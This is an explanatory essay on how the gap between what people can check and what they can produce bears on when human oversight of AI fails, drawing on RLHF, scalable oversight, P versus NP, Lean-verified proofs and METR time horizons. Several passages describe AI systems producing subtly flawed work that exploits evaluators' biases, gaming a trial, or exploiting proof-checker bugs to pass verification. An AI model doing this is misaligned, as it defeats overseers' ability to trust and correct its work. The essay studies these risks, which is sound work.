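# The gap between what people can check and what they can produce, as a measure of when AI oversight will fail

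## What is the gap between checking and producing, and why does oversight depend on it?

The gap between checking and producing is the difference between the hardest work that people can reliably judge and the hardest work that they can reliably do. For example, in 1876 the mathematician Édouard Lucas proved that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, but he could not find its factors. Frank Nelson Cole found them, and in 1903 he showed the American Mathematical Society on a blackboard that 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287 equals 2⁶⁷ − 1. He later said the search had taken him "three years of Sundays". The check took under an hour by hand, and anyone who knew long multiplication could follow it.

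AI safety researchers study this gap because people control AI systems largely by checking what the systems produce. If people can judge work that is better than they could produce, they can supervise a system that outperforms them, up to a point. Measuring the gap well might show where that point lies before AI systems reach it.

### Where oversight relies on checking

*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists several oversight activities, including monitoring outputs, checking their accuracy, asking for explanations, intervening when a system malfunctions and taking over manual control. Even the last two depend on judgement, because a person must notice that something is wrong before they can intervene at the right moment. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) analyses, relies on the same ability. It requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system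 is not only present while it runs but also able to interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system.

People's judgements also shape the models themselves, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought the method to modern neural networks. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a player in an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict the answers. The player or robot then practised against the reward model, adjusting its behaviour to earn higher predicted scores, while new comparisons kept coming in. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

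$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If two options have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person chooses either one is 50%. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Training the reward model means adjusting its scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3. A team of 40 contractors first wrote model answers for the system to start from, then ranked its outputs on about 33,000 prompts. The contractors preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained this way, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model absorbed the judgement of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers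 instructing them. RLHF therefore depends on the checking ability of whoever does the rating, which may fall well short of the best human expert's. Companies still collect such judgements. Anthropic's 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company gives to crowd workers.

### Imitation and ratings as training signals

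The obvious alternative to ratings is to train the model to imitate examples of people doing a task. But Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argue in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that demonstrations require the user to know roughly the best way to do the task already, so a system that follows them will not usually become strongly superhuman. People can't demonstrate some tasks at all, such as moving a simulated robot that has many joints and a non-human body. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people "can only *recognize* the desired behavior", and they used about an hour of feedback to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

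*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared training on human-written examples with training on human ratings, using Reddit posts and the short summaries their posters had written. When a model was trained to imitate those summaries, human raters preferred its output to the originals 43% of the time. For a model one tenth the size, trained on ratings, the figure was 61%. Raters preferred a larger model trained on ratings about 65% of the time, even after a correction for its longer summaries. Part of the explanation is that imitation training gives weight to every human example, including the bad ones, and does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym.

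The result is a little weaker than it looks. The model beat originals that Reddit users happened to write, which doesn't show that it would beat a careful human writer. Raters' preferences also served as both the training signal and the final score. But the direction of the result fits the theory. Imitation limits a model roughly to what people can produce, although a model that imitates many people can be faster than any of them and combine what they know. Training on ratings limits it to what people can judge, so switching to ratings helps only if people can judge better work than they can produce. The switch also has a drawback, since training reinforces any flaw that raters approve.

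### The two limits

In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described a plot of task difficulty against AI progress. As AI improves, it can do harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not rise. Leike expected RLHF to start failing at about the point where AI can do tasks too hard for people to reliably evaluate. Adding a line for the tasks people can do themselves would also show the gap between what they can check and what they can produce.

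Suppose that programming tasks run from 0 to 100 in difficulty, and that "reliably" means succeeding nine times out of ten. In this example, people can reliably write correct programs up to difficulty 40, which is their producing limit. They can reliably tell a correct program from a faulty one up to difficulty 65, which is their checking limit, so the gap is 25 points.

When the AI can handle tasks of difficulty 30, oversight is easy, if tedious, because people could do the work themselves and compare. At 55, the AI writes programs that its overseers could not have written, but they can still tell good programs from bad ones. This ability to check work they couldn't produce makes RLHF attractive. Leike and colleagues based their 2018 proposal on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour, which would let users train systems for tasks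 beyond their own ability. How widely this assumption holds is disputed. At 80, the overseers can no longer judge the AI's work well.

When tasks exceed the limit of what overseers can reliably check, their approval becomes weaker evidence that the work is correct. Suppose 60 of every 100 programs an AI writes are correct. Overseers working within their limit might approve 57 of the 60 good programs and 4 of the 40 bad ones, so 93% of the approved programs are correct. Far beyond the limit, they might approve 48 of the good programs and 32 of the bad ones, so only 60% of the approved programs are correct, the same share as if nobody had checked. Yet the overseers still read the programs and reject one in five, and they may feel as confident as before. People's success at checking declines gradually as tasks get harder, so where the limit falls depends on the success rate one chooses to require.

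Training on such approvals makes the problem worse. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that when evaluators do not check carefully, a model may learn to give answers that look good to them but are systematically flawed in ways that exploit human biases.

In January 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment was still "on easy mode" because people could still read and understand what the models produced. He expected that once they no longer could, the work would resemble trying to raise a score on a test that researchers can neither look at nor fully trust. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, his colleague Evan Hubinger agreed that overseeing systems smarter than people was the crucial problem and that nobody had yet seen how well existing methods would work on it.

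All of this concerns unaided oversight, in which people judge AI work without help from other AI systems. Methods meant to extend oversight beyond what people can do unaided are called scalable oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Most of the proposed methods give the human overseer an AI assistant. In his talk, Leike imagined a language model that writes an entire code base, with too many places for a person to check for subtle bugs. A second model could point to a suspect line and supply an input that makes the code fail. The overseer would then only have to confirm a specific bug, which is far less work than finding it. A good enough assistant therefore raises the limit on what people can check.

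### Three comparisons that share a name

People use the idea of a gap for three different comparisons, and a result about one of them may say little about the others.

Cole's lecture illustrates the difference between what people can check and what people can produce, with no AI involved. Comparing the two shows how much work people can supervise but could not do themselves.

Whether oversight works depends on how what humans can check compares with what AI can produce. In July 2026, the AI model Fable helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture, open since 1939, concerns maps built from polynomials, which send each point in space to another point. It states that if such a map changes volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere (a constant "Jacobian determinant"), then it can be reversed. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote out the counterexample in three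 lines in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place, so no inverse can exist. Substituting the points takes only school arithmetic, and Tao called the whole check "an extremely quick verification". The formula fits into a single social media post, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* observed. On this problem, AI had gone beyond what human mathematicians had managed to produce, but the result was still well within what they could check. The reverse could easily be true of Leike's code base, where every line might be within a competent programmer's ability but the whole might still be too much for any reviewer to check.

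A model's ability to check can also be compared with its own ability to produce. Saunders and colleagues trained models to answer questions, judge whether an answer contains flaws, and write critiques that name the flaws, then compared how well the same model did each. Such results matter for anyone who wants models to grade their own work or assist human overseers, but they do not show the limit of what people can check. A model could be an excellent judge of its own proofs even if no person could follow the proofs or the verdicts.

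### What the forecast takes for granted

In the two-limit picture, unaided oversight should fail when the AI's ability reaches the limit of what people can check, so we can forecast the failure by measuring that limit and tracking the AI's ability. This forecast depends on three assumptions, none of them obviously true.

The measure assumes that one scale of difficulty fits both people and AI. Leike and colleagues noted in 2018 that "easier" might refer to labour, effort, the number of insights required or something like the formal difficulty classes of computer science, and these may rank tasks differently. Tasks that are equally hard to produce may also differ in how hard they are to check. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which discusses AI in university mathematics, points out that a student can confirm a result they could never have found if an easy check happens to exist, but that oversight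 requires real competence if none does. There is an easy check for the factors of a large number but not for economic policy, one of Leike's own examples, and he doubted that anyone has a good way of telling which policies are good. AI seems more likely to pass the limit of what people can check at different times in different kinds of work than in all of them at once.

The forecast also assumes that the checking limit stays the same whoever produced the work. Otherwise, a limit measured on work by humans or last year's model would not apply to the next model. There is some evidence against this assumption. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models gave answers that were harder to critique. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in biology and chemistry lists, among the model's weaknesses, "a tendency to make mistakes that require significant expertise to catch". If that pattern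 is general, the checking limit falls as the AI's ability rises, and the AI reaches it sooner than forecast. The limit could also rise, since a better model might write clearer proofs and tidier code.

Finally, people need time to check. The contractors in the 2017 experiments answered a typical comparison in three to five seconds, and a whole experiment used at most five hours of human time. Reviewing a code base properly can take weeks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) counts both expertise and resources, such as human labour and monitoring tools, as part of an organisation's capacity for oversight, and adds that an organisation with this capacity may still forgo oversight because of cost or negligence. An engineer who could find the fault in a program given two days, but who approves it after two minutes, lets the fault through despite being able to find it.

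## Is checking always easier than producing?

The hope that people can supervise systems more capable than themselves depends on the general claim that judging work is easier than doing it. Computer scientists have a precise version of this claim, about two classes of problem called P and NP.

P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a short proof, or certificate, that a computer can check quickly. One example is whether some of the numbers in a list of 60 whole numbers add up to exactly one million. If some do, those numbers are the certificate, and checking them takes at most 59 additions. To find them, however, there are 2⁶⁰ possible selections to search, and a computer testing a billion a second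 would need more than 36 years to try them all. Cleverer methods are much faster on a list this short, but the running time of every known method grows exponentially as the list and the numbers get longer.

Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker who can solve a problem quickly can ignore the certificate. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains problems outside P, whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. This conjecture, P ≠ NP, is the usual formal reason for thinking that checking is easier than producing.

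It is weaker support than it looks. A problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are quick to check, because that is how computer scientists define the class. So P ≠ NP would mean that *among problems whose solutions are easy to check*, some are hard to solve. It would not tell anyone how many of the tasks they care about are in NP to begin with. The definition is also lopsided, since it guarantees a certificate for "yes" and nothing for "no". Someone who claims that no selection from the list adds up to a million may have no short way to prove it. Many claims that matter to an overseer have this form, such as the claim that a program contains no security flaw. (Complexity theorists put claims of absence in a mirror-image class, co-NP, and more complicated claims in a hierarchy above both.)

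### The everyday case for the claim

In his 2023 talk, Leike argued that evaluation is easier than generation in many areas besides computer science. Spectators can tell who is winning a match and who is playing well without being able to play at that level. If they couldn't tell, he said, there would be no professional athletes, because nobody would know who was good. A shopper can tell which smartphone they prefer far more easily than they could build one. A chess program can learn by playing legal moves and finding out who won, without anyone having to understand its strategy.

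These examples are closer to the work people delegate than P and NP are. But people designed sports and games to have clear winners, so these examples favour the claim that checking is easier. Even in chess, only the final result is easy to judge. Telling whether a move in the middle of the game was good can take nearly as much skill as finding it.

Leike himself mentioned some exceptions. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a given scribble is your signature. An audience member objected that digital signatures are very hard to produce without the secret key, while anyone can verify them. Both kinds of signature serve the same purpose, but cryptographers designed the digital kind to be checkable. So how hard work is to check depends partly on the form in which people ask for it. Leike's main question was whether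 the exceptions include the tasks that matter, and he thought that research, including alignment research, was not an exception.

### A task that is trivial to do and impossible to check

The alignment researcher John Wentworth offered a counterexample. The producer has to write a program that eventually stops running, or halts, and the checker has to decide whether a given program halts. A beginner can write a one-line program that prints "hello" and stops, but checking is harder because no method can determine for every program whether it halts.

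Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always correctly determine whether any given program will eventually halt. Suppose such a checker, H, existed. A programmer could then write a program, D, that runs H on D's own code, loops forever if the verdict is "halts", and stops at once if the verdict is "never halts". H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

When a question has only one right answer, checking is never harder than producing, because a checker can redo the work and compare. Checking can be harder when there are many right answers. In Wentworth's example, the producer chooses which program to submit, and a checker who writes a different halting program learns nothing about whether the submitted program halts. In either case, an overseer who couldn't have done the work can't check it by redoing it.

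The counterexample refutes the claim that checking is easier for every task, but it is less clear whether it matters for oversight. Turing's proof rules out a single method that works on all programs, but an overseer has just one program to judge, and that program either halts or doesn't. By this argument, the counterexample is a problem for oversight only if some particular program is easier to write than to check.

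Such programs exist. Suppose a programmer picks a secret password of 30 random characters and scrambles it with a one-way function, which nobody can feasibly reverse. She then writes a program that scrambles every possible 30-character password in turn, stops if a result matches her scrambled password, and otherwise loops forever. She knows the program halts because she chose the password. Anyone else might have to run it for longer than the age of the universe to find out. So the reply is wrong if it means that single instances are always easy to check.

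But an overseer can also ask for the password, and a single calculation then settles the question. If the programmer refuses, the overseer can reject the program and request one that obviously halts. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, defended the general claim by pointing out that someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches high does not have to judge a pile of 6.0000001 inches, because they can ask for a taller one.

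Sending work back works well when a simple, clear version would do the job. It helps less when any useful version would be too complicated to be clear, as may be true of a large code base. Sending work back also assumes that the overseer can tell which work is doubtful. Wentworth replied that a producer who wants to get past the overseer will search for work that looks fine but isn't, so the overseer will have no reason to send it back.

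How often this would succeed is partly an empirical question. Christiano asked for an example of software with a security hole that is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth answered that people would mostly not notice such cases, so their apparent absence was weak evidence. He also cited jury trials, where one lawyer can explain what is wrong with the other's argument and the jury may still get it wrong. Christiano replied that he had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. He said laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. He also argued that difficulty comes in degrees, so researchers can look for flaws that take one hour to notice, or 10, or 100. They can do this in areas where the truth eventually comes out, such as security, where someone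 who claims to have found a hole can prove it by breaking in.

That seems the more useful way to put the question. Turing's theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how hard it is to check the programs, proofs and reports people actually ask for.

### "Easier" and "easy"

Christiano's own everyday examples were that reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it. Wentworth objected that this is true only because nobody expects reviewers or investigators to catch everything. If missing an error in a paper carried the death penalty, he suggested, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that if *making* an error carried the death penalty, nobody would feel competent to write papers either. A fair comparison has to hold both jobs to the same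 standard. Even then, the checker is at a disadvantage in security, because an attacker can focus on hiding one flaw while a defender has to search everywhere.

Wentworth also believes that ordinary products are full of defects that buyers never notice. His best-known example is the single-hose portable air conditioner. It blows some of the room's air outside along with the waste heat, and warm air leaks in from outdoors to replace it. A buyer who feels cold air from the front may never realise how much cooling they are losing.

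Critics answered that hidden defects in refrigerators and keyboards show that checking is hard, but not that it is as hard as producing. To show that, Wentworth would have to argue that people could build a better refrigerator from scratch with less effort than it takes to notice what is wrong with the one in the shop. If a design takes 1,000 hours to produce and 100 hours to check properly, checking is ten times easier, yet a buyer with ten minutes will still miss the fault.

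Knowing whether checking is easier than producing helps someone choose between hiring an expert and doing the job themselves, but an overseer deciding whether to rely on an AI's work needs to know whether checking is easy enough to do well with the time and skill available. Even if people can check much more than they can produce, the AI's work may be beyond what they can check. Wentworth adds that being unable to check one essential property is enough to cause trouble. If a system is safe only when it isn't deceiving its operators, and they can't check for deception, checking everything else won't tell them whether the system is safe.

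### Results from 2026 that went beyond human work

Several AI results from 2026 exceeded what people had produced before, and they varied widely in how hard they were to check.

The easiest was a factorisation. RSA challenge numbers are products of two large primes, published to test how hard it is to recover the primes. From 2020 to September 2026, the largest one publicly factored was 829 bits long. PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) that Stephen Weis of Anthropic had used Claude to factor one of 896 bits, or 270 decimal digits. As with Cole's result, anyone can check the answer with one multiplication, which now takes a laptop a fraction of a second. Weis also said that many organisations with fleets of graphics chips in data centres could now break 1,024-bit keys. Multiplication can't confirm that claim, because it is about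 costs and skills, and the most convincing check would be for someone to break such a key.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was nearly as easy to check, but Tao thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to have found it. A proof would have had to cover every polynomial map of the relevant kind. Because the conjecture was false, one map and three points were enough to disprove it.

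Not every disproof is so short. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. A disproof has to show that larger and larger arrangements of points keep exceeding the conjectured rate, which no single arrangement can do, so checking it means following an argument. When an internal OpenAI model produced a disproof in May 2026, nine outside mathematicians verified it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). People could still check the result, but they had to be experts.

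A discovery in biology was harder to assess. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reported that the new system's function was still unknown in early October. Other scientists can look up a DNA sequence in a database, but they need laboratory work to find out what the enzymes do. Even the system's novelty was hard to establish. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, though he did not allege deliberate copying. An outsider would not have found that work in the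 published literature.

### How mathematicians checked the Riemann proof in a day

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the points at which the zeta function equals zero. If it is true, the prime numbers are spread out about as regularly as they could be. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had developed with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published no paper, only about 17 million lines of computer code. A person reading one line per second, eight hours a day, would need about 590 days to read it all.

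The code was in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from what came before. This doesn't require understanding why the proof works.

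Eight days earlier, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had explained how far to trust such code. He posed four questions, which are especially important when an AI wrote the code. Does the formal statement match the theorem people have in mind? Does the code compile, meaning that the computer can process all of it without errors? Does it prove that statement and not a different one? And does it exploit a bug in Lean?

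*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) contains a timed log of the checks that Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. All 175,187 modules of the proof had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release, and Lean's kernel had accepted every module by about 18:17. An independently written checker, nanoda, accepted the whole proof at 19:05 after running for 27 minutes and 42 seconds. Dozens of other people also compiled the code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof met all four of Buzzard's criteria, a process that took them about a day.

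A human reader still has to answer Buzzard's first question. He gave a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* does not equal *cⁿ*. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. An expert would spot the mistake at once, but some statements are much longer. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in the standard library. In October, OpenAI had released 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have been misled.

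The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case. Its statement was already in Mathlib, a library of nearly 300,000 formal theorems, and experts had vetted it carefully. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

The last of Buzzard's questions concerns the checking software itself. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, as AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner had never seen an agent try this without being told to, but he built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that, assuming standard set theory, it cannot accept a false theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities used it alongside several other checkers written in different programming languages, so a false proof would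 have had to pass all of them.

On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, a year earlier than planned. Masullo had written it without AI, attempting to prove a more general form of the hypothesis, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. Masullo's draft was a tiny fraction of the length of Alpöge's proof and people could read it, but it was far harder to certify. Ordinary written proofs leave gaps for the reader to fill, and De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* describes them as often incomplete and full of tacit assumptions.

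Checking that a theorem is true is a narrower task than understanding why it is true. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well mathematicians had "digested" them, and put the Riemann proof last. Human experts had unpacked an earlier AI proof of a weaker result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). De Toffoli and Duede argue that something that gives people no insight is not really a proof. An overseer who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can rely on Lean's check without settling whether a proof must give insight. An overseer who wants to know whether the method will work elsewhere, or whether the written explanation is right, needs more than Lean's check. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis,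 Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI result on fluid dynamics did not match the written proof.

### What makes checking cheap

The factors of an RSA number, the three points in the Jacobian counterexample and the secret password are all short certificates. The producer may have worked for years to find them, but the checker can ignore that work. Claims that something exists are the most likely to have certificates. A claim that something never happens usually needs a longer argument.

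A long argument can still be easy to check if a machine can do it, but someone first has to put the argument into a form the machine can read. This used to take enormous effort. Hales estimates that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Checking such a proof can also take a lot of computing power. Buzzard writes in the Xena Project post that his own computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of code, and that he could compile them only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

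Even a perfect check only shows that the work meets its specification, so the specification has to capture what people want. Mathematical specifications can do this with unusual precision. In *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, Hullman (2026) discusses a thought experiment by Tao in which an AI designs a cancer treatment. The treatment has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a phase 3 trial, but nobody understands how the AI found it. As Hullman explains it, the worry is that the AI might have passed by exploiting a weakness in the trial. Patients want a treatment that works, and a trial is only an approximate test of that.

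Checking is also easier when people can divide the work into parts and judge each one separately. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project to formalise the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. The organisers drew up a "blueprint" showing every statement in the proof and which others it depended on. Software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend could then each take on one statement. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) similarly reports that automated checkers let people reassemble the pieces of a proof with confidence that every one is correct.

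Other work is harder to classify. A programmer can often review a colleague's finished feature much faster than they could have written it. But whether the feature was the right one to build depends on the plan for the whole product, and whether that plan was right may depend on what customers do months later.

That delay is itself a problem, because fast feedback lets people test many pieces of work and correct the judgements they got wrong. A chess game is decided within hours and a multiplication can be checked almost instantly, but a drug trial can take years. The effects of a new tax may take even longer to appear, and by then so much else has changed that economists can disagree about whether the tax caused them.

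## How can the gap be expressed as a number?

Researchers can try to measure the gap for work that people can judge within hours or days. The simplest way is to compare the hours people spend checking with the hours they spend producing. They can also ask how difficult a task must be before people fail at each job, or count how often checkers approve incorrect work.

### Hours to check against hours to produce

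If an accountant needs eight hours to prepare a set of accounts and a colleague needs two to check them, the time ratio is 2/8, or 0.25. A lower ratio means a wider gap. Replacing hours with wages gives a cost ratio. If Cole worked for five hours on each of his Sundays, his search for the factorisation took about 780 hours and the check took less than one, so the time ratio is below about 1/780.

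Calculating the ratio properly requires timing both production and checking on the same tasks and to the same standard. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, comes fairly close. It contains 1,320 tasks that professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and industrial engineers, based on their own work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other professionals in the same occupation compared finished work by people and by AI models without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

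In an appendix, Patwardhan and colleagues report that a deliverable took an average of 404 minutes to produce, at a cost of $361 in wages, and 109 minutes to review, at a cost of $86. The ratio of review to production is therefore 0.27 for time and 0.24 for cost. The experts estimated their own production times, and other professionals reviewed those estimates, while software recorded the review times. The paper's summary statistics give a longer average production time of 9.49 hours for the same 220 tasks, which would lower the time ratio to 0.19.

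The ratio has a practical meaning. Suppose an expert asks a model for a deliverable, reviews it, and does the whole job personally if the result isn't good enough. Let *M* be the model's working time, *R* the review time, *H* the time the expert would need alone, and *w* the chance that the model's deliverable is good enough. The expected time is

$$M + R + (1-w)H$$

This is less than *H* only if *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*. Models took only a few minutes, so the break-even point is close to the time ratio, at about 28%. GPT-4o's deliverables beat the human ones 12.5% of the time, so by this calculation using it would have slowed experts down. GPT-5 won 39% of the time and would have made them 1.12 times as fast. It produced its deliverables 90 times faster than people did, but reviewing and redoing the work would have used up nearly all of the time saved. Later models are much better,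 but even a model that always won could make these experts only about 3.6 times as fast, unless they also reviewed faster.

### What a ranking leaves out

The graders spent those 109 minutes ranking deliverables, not certifying that any of them was correct. A grader can rank two reports once they see that one is clearly worse, even if both contain the same serious error. Rankings are enough for RLHF and for choosing the best of several outputs, but an engineer signing off a bridge design needs to know whether it is safe.

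Certifying a deliverable might take more or less time than ranking it. The graders had to read at least two deliverables and justify their choice in detail. Someone certifying a single report could avoid both, but might have to recalculate every figure in it.

A deliverable that loses a comparison can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked new experts to rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's version was the better one.

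Experts often disagreed about the original comparisons too. Two graders agreed 71% of the time on average, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins. This counts the same verdict as full agreement, opposite verdicts as none, and a tie called by only one grader as half.

To see what 71% implies, suppose that there are no ties, that one deliverable really is better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability *a*. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

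$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.71$$

which gives *a* ≈ 0.82. Even on these generous assumptions, an expert gets almost one comparison in five wrong. If researchers used one expert's verdicts as ground truth, a flawless checker would seem to be right only 82% of the time. It may also be that many of these pairs have no better deliverable, and that "correct" can mean no more than "what most experts prefer". Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's.

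A more basic limitation is that the time ratio can't be calculated for someone who could never do the task, because there is no production time to divide by. GDPval's graders worked in the relevant occupation, so they could presumably have done most of the tasks themselves. But overseers most need to know whether they can check work on tasks they could never do.

### METR's measure of producing

A measure based on difficulty avoids that problem, because it needs only a scale for the tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. This is a producing limit like the one in the earlier example, but measured in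 hours instead of on a scale from 0 to 100. It doesn't measure how long the agent works, which is usually much less.

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. (It uses the geometric mean, which reduces the influence of very slow attempts.) It then runs an AI agent on each task six times, and a program scores the results. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *h*:

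$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 h$$

Here α reflects the agent's ability, and β how sharply its chances of success fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). If *h* is in minutes, an agent with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2⁷, or 128 minutes. If the same agent has to succeed 80% of the time, the left side is about 1.39 and the horizon shrinks to 26 minutes.

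The horizons have grown quickly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4's as about 4 minutes. METR put Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours. By May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

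The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish work that takes a person about a working week. Faisal says the length of tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. The original long-run trend was one doubling every six to seven months, but growth since 2024 has been faster. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

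### How far to trust the horizons

The growth rate is much better established than any single horizon. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Cotra gives 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%, though the models had not changed.

The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the 228 tasks and relied on an expert's figure, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November update are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the effect of such uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical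 difference between two people, would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

An error like that hardly affects a growth rate, because it shifts the results for old and new models alike. But it could invalidate a comparison between an AI's horizon on one set of tasks and people's checking limit on another. If researchers measured both on the same tasks, most of the error would cancel out.

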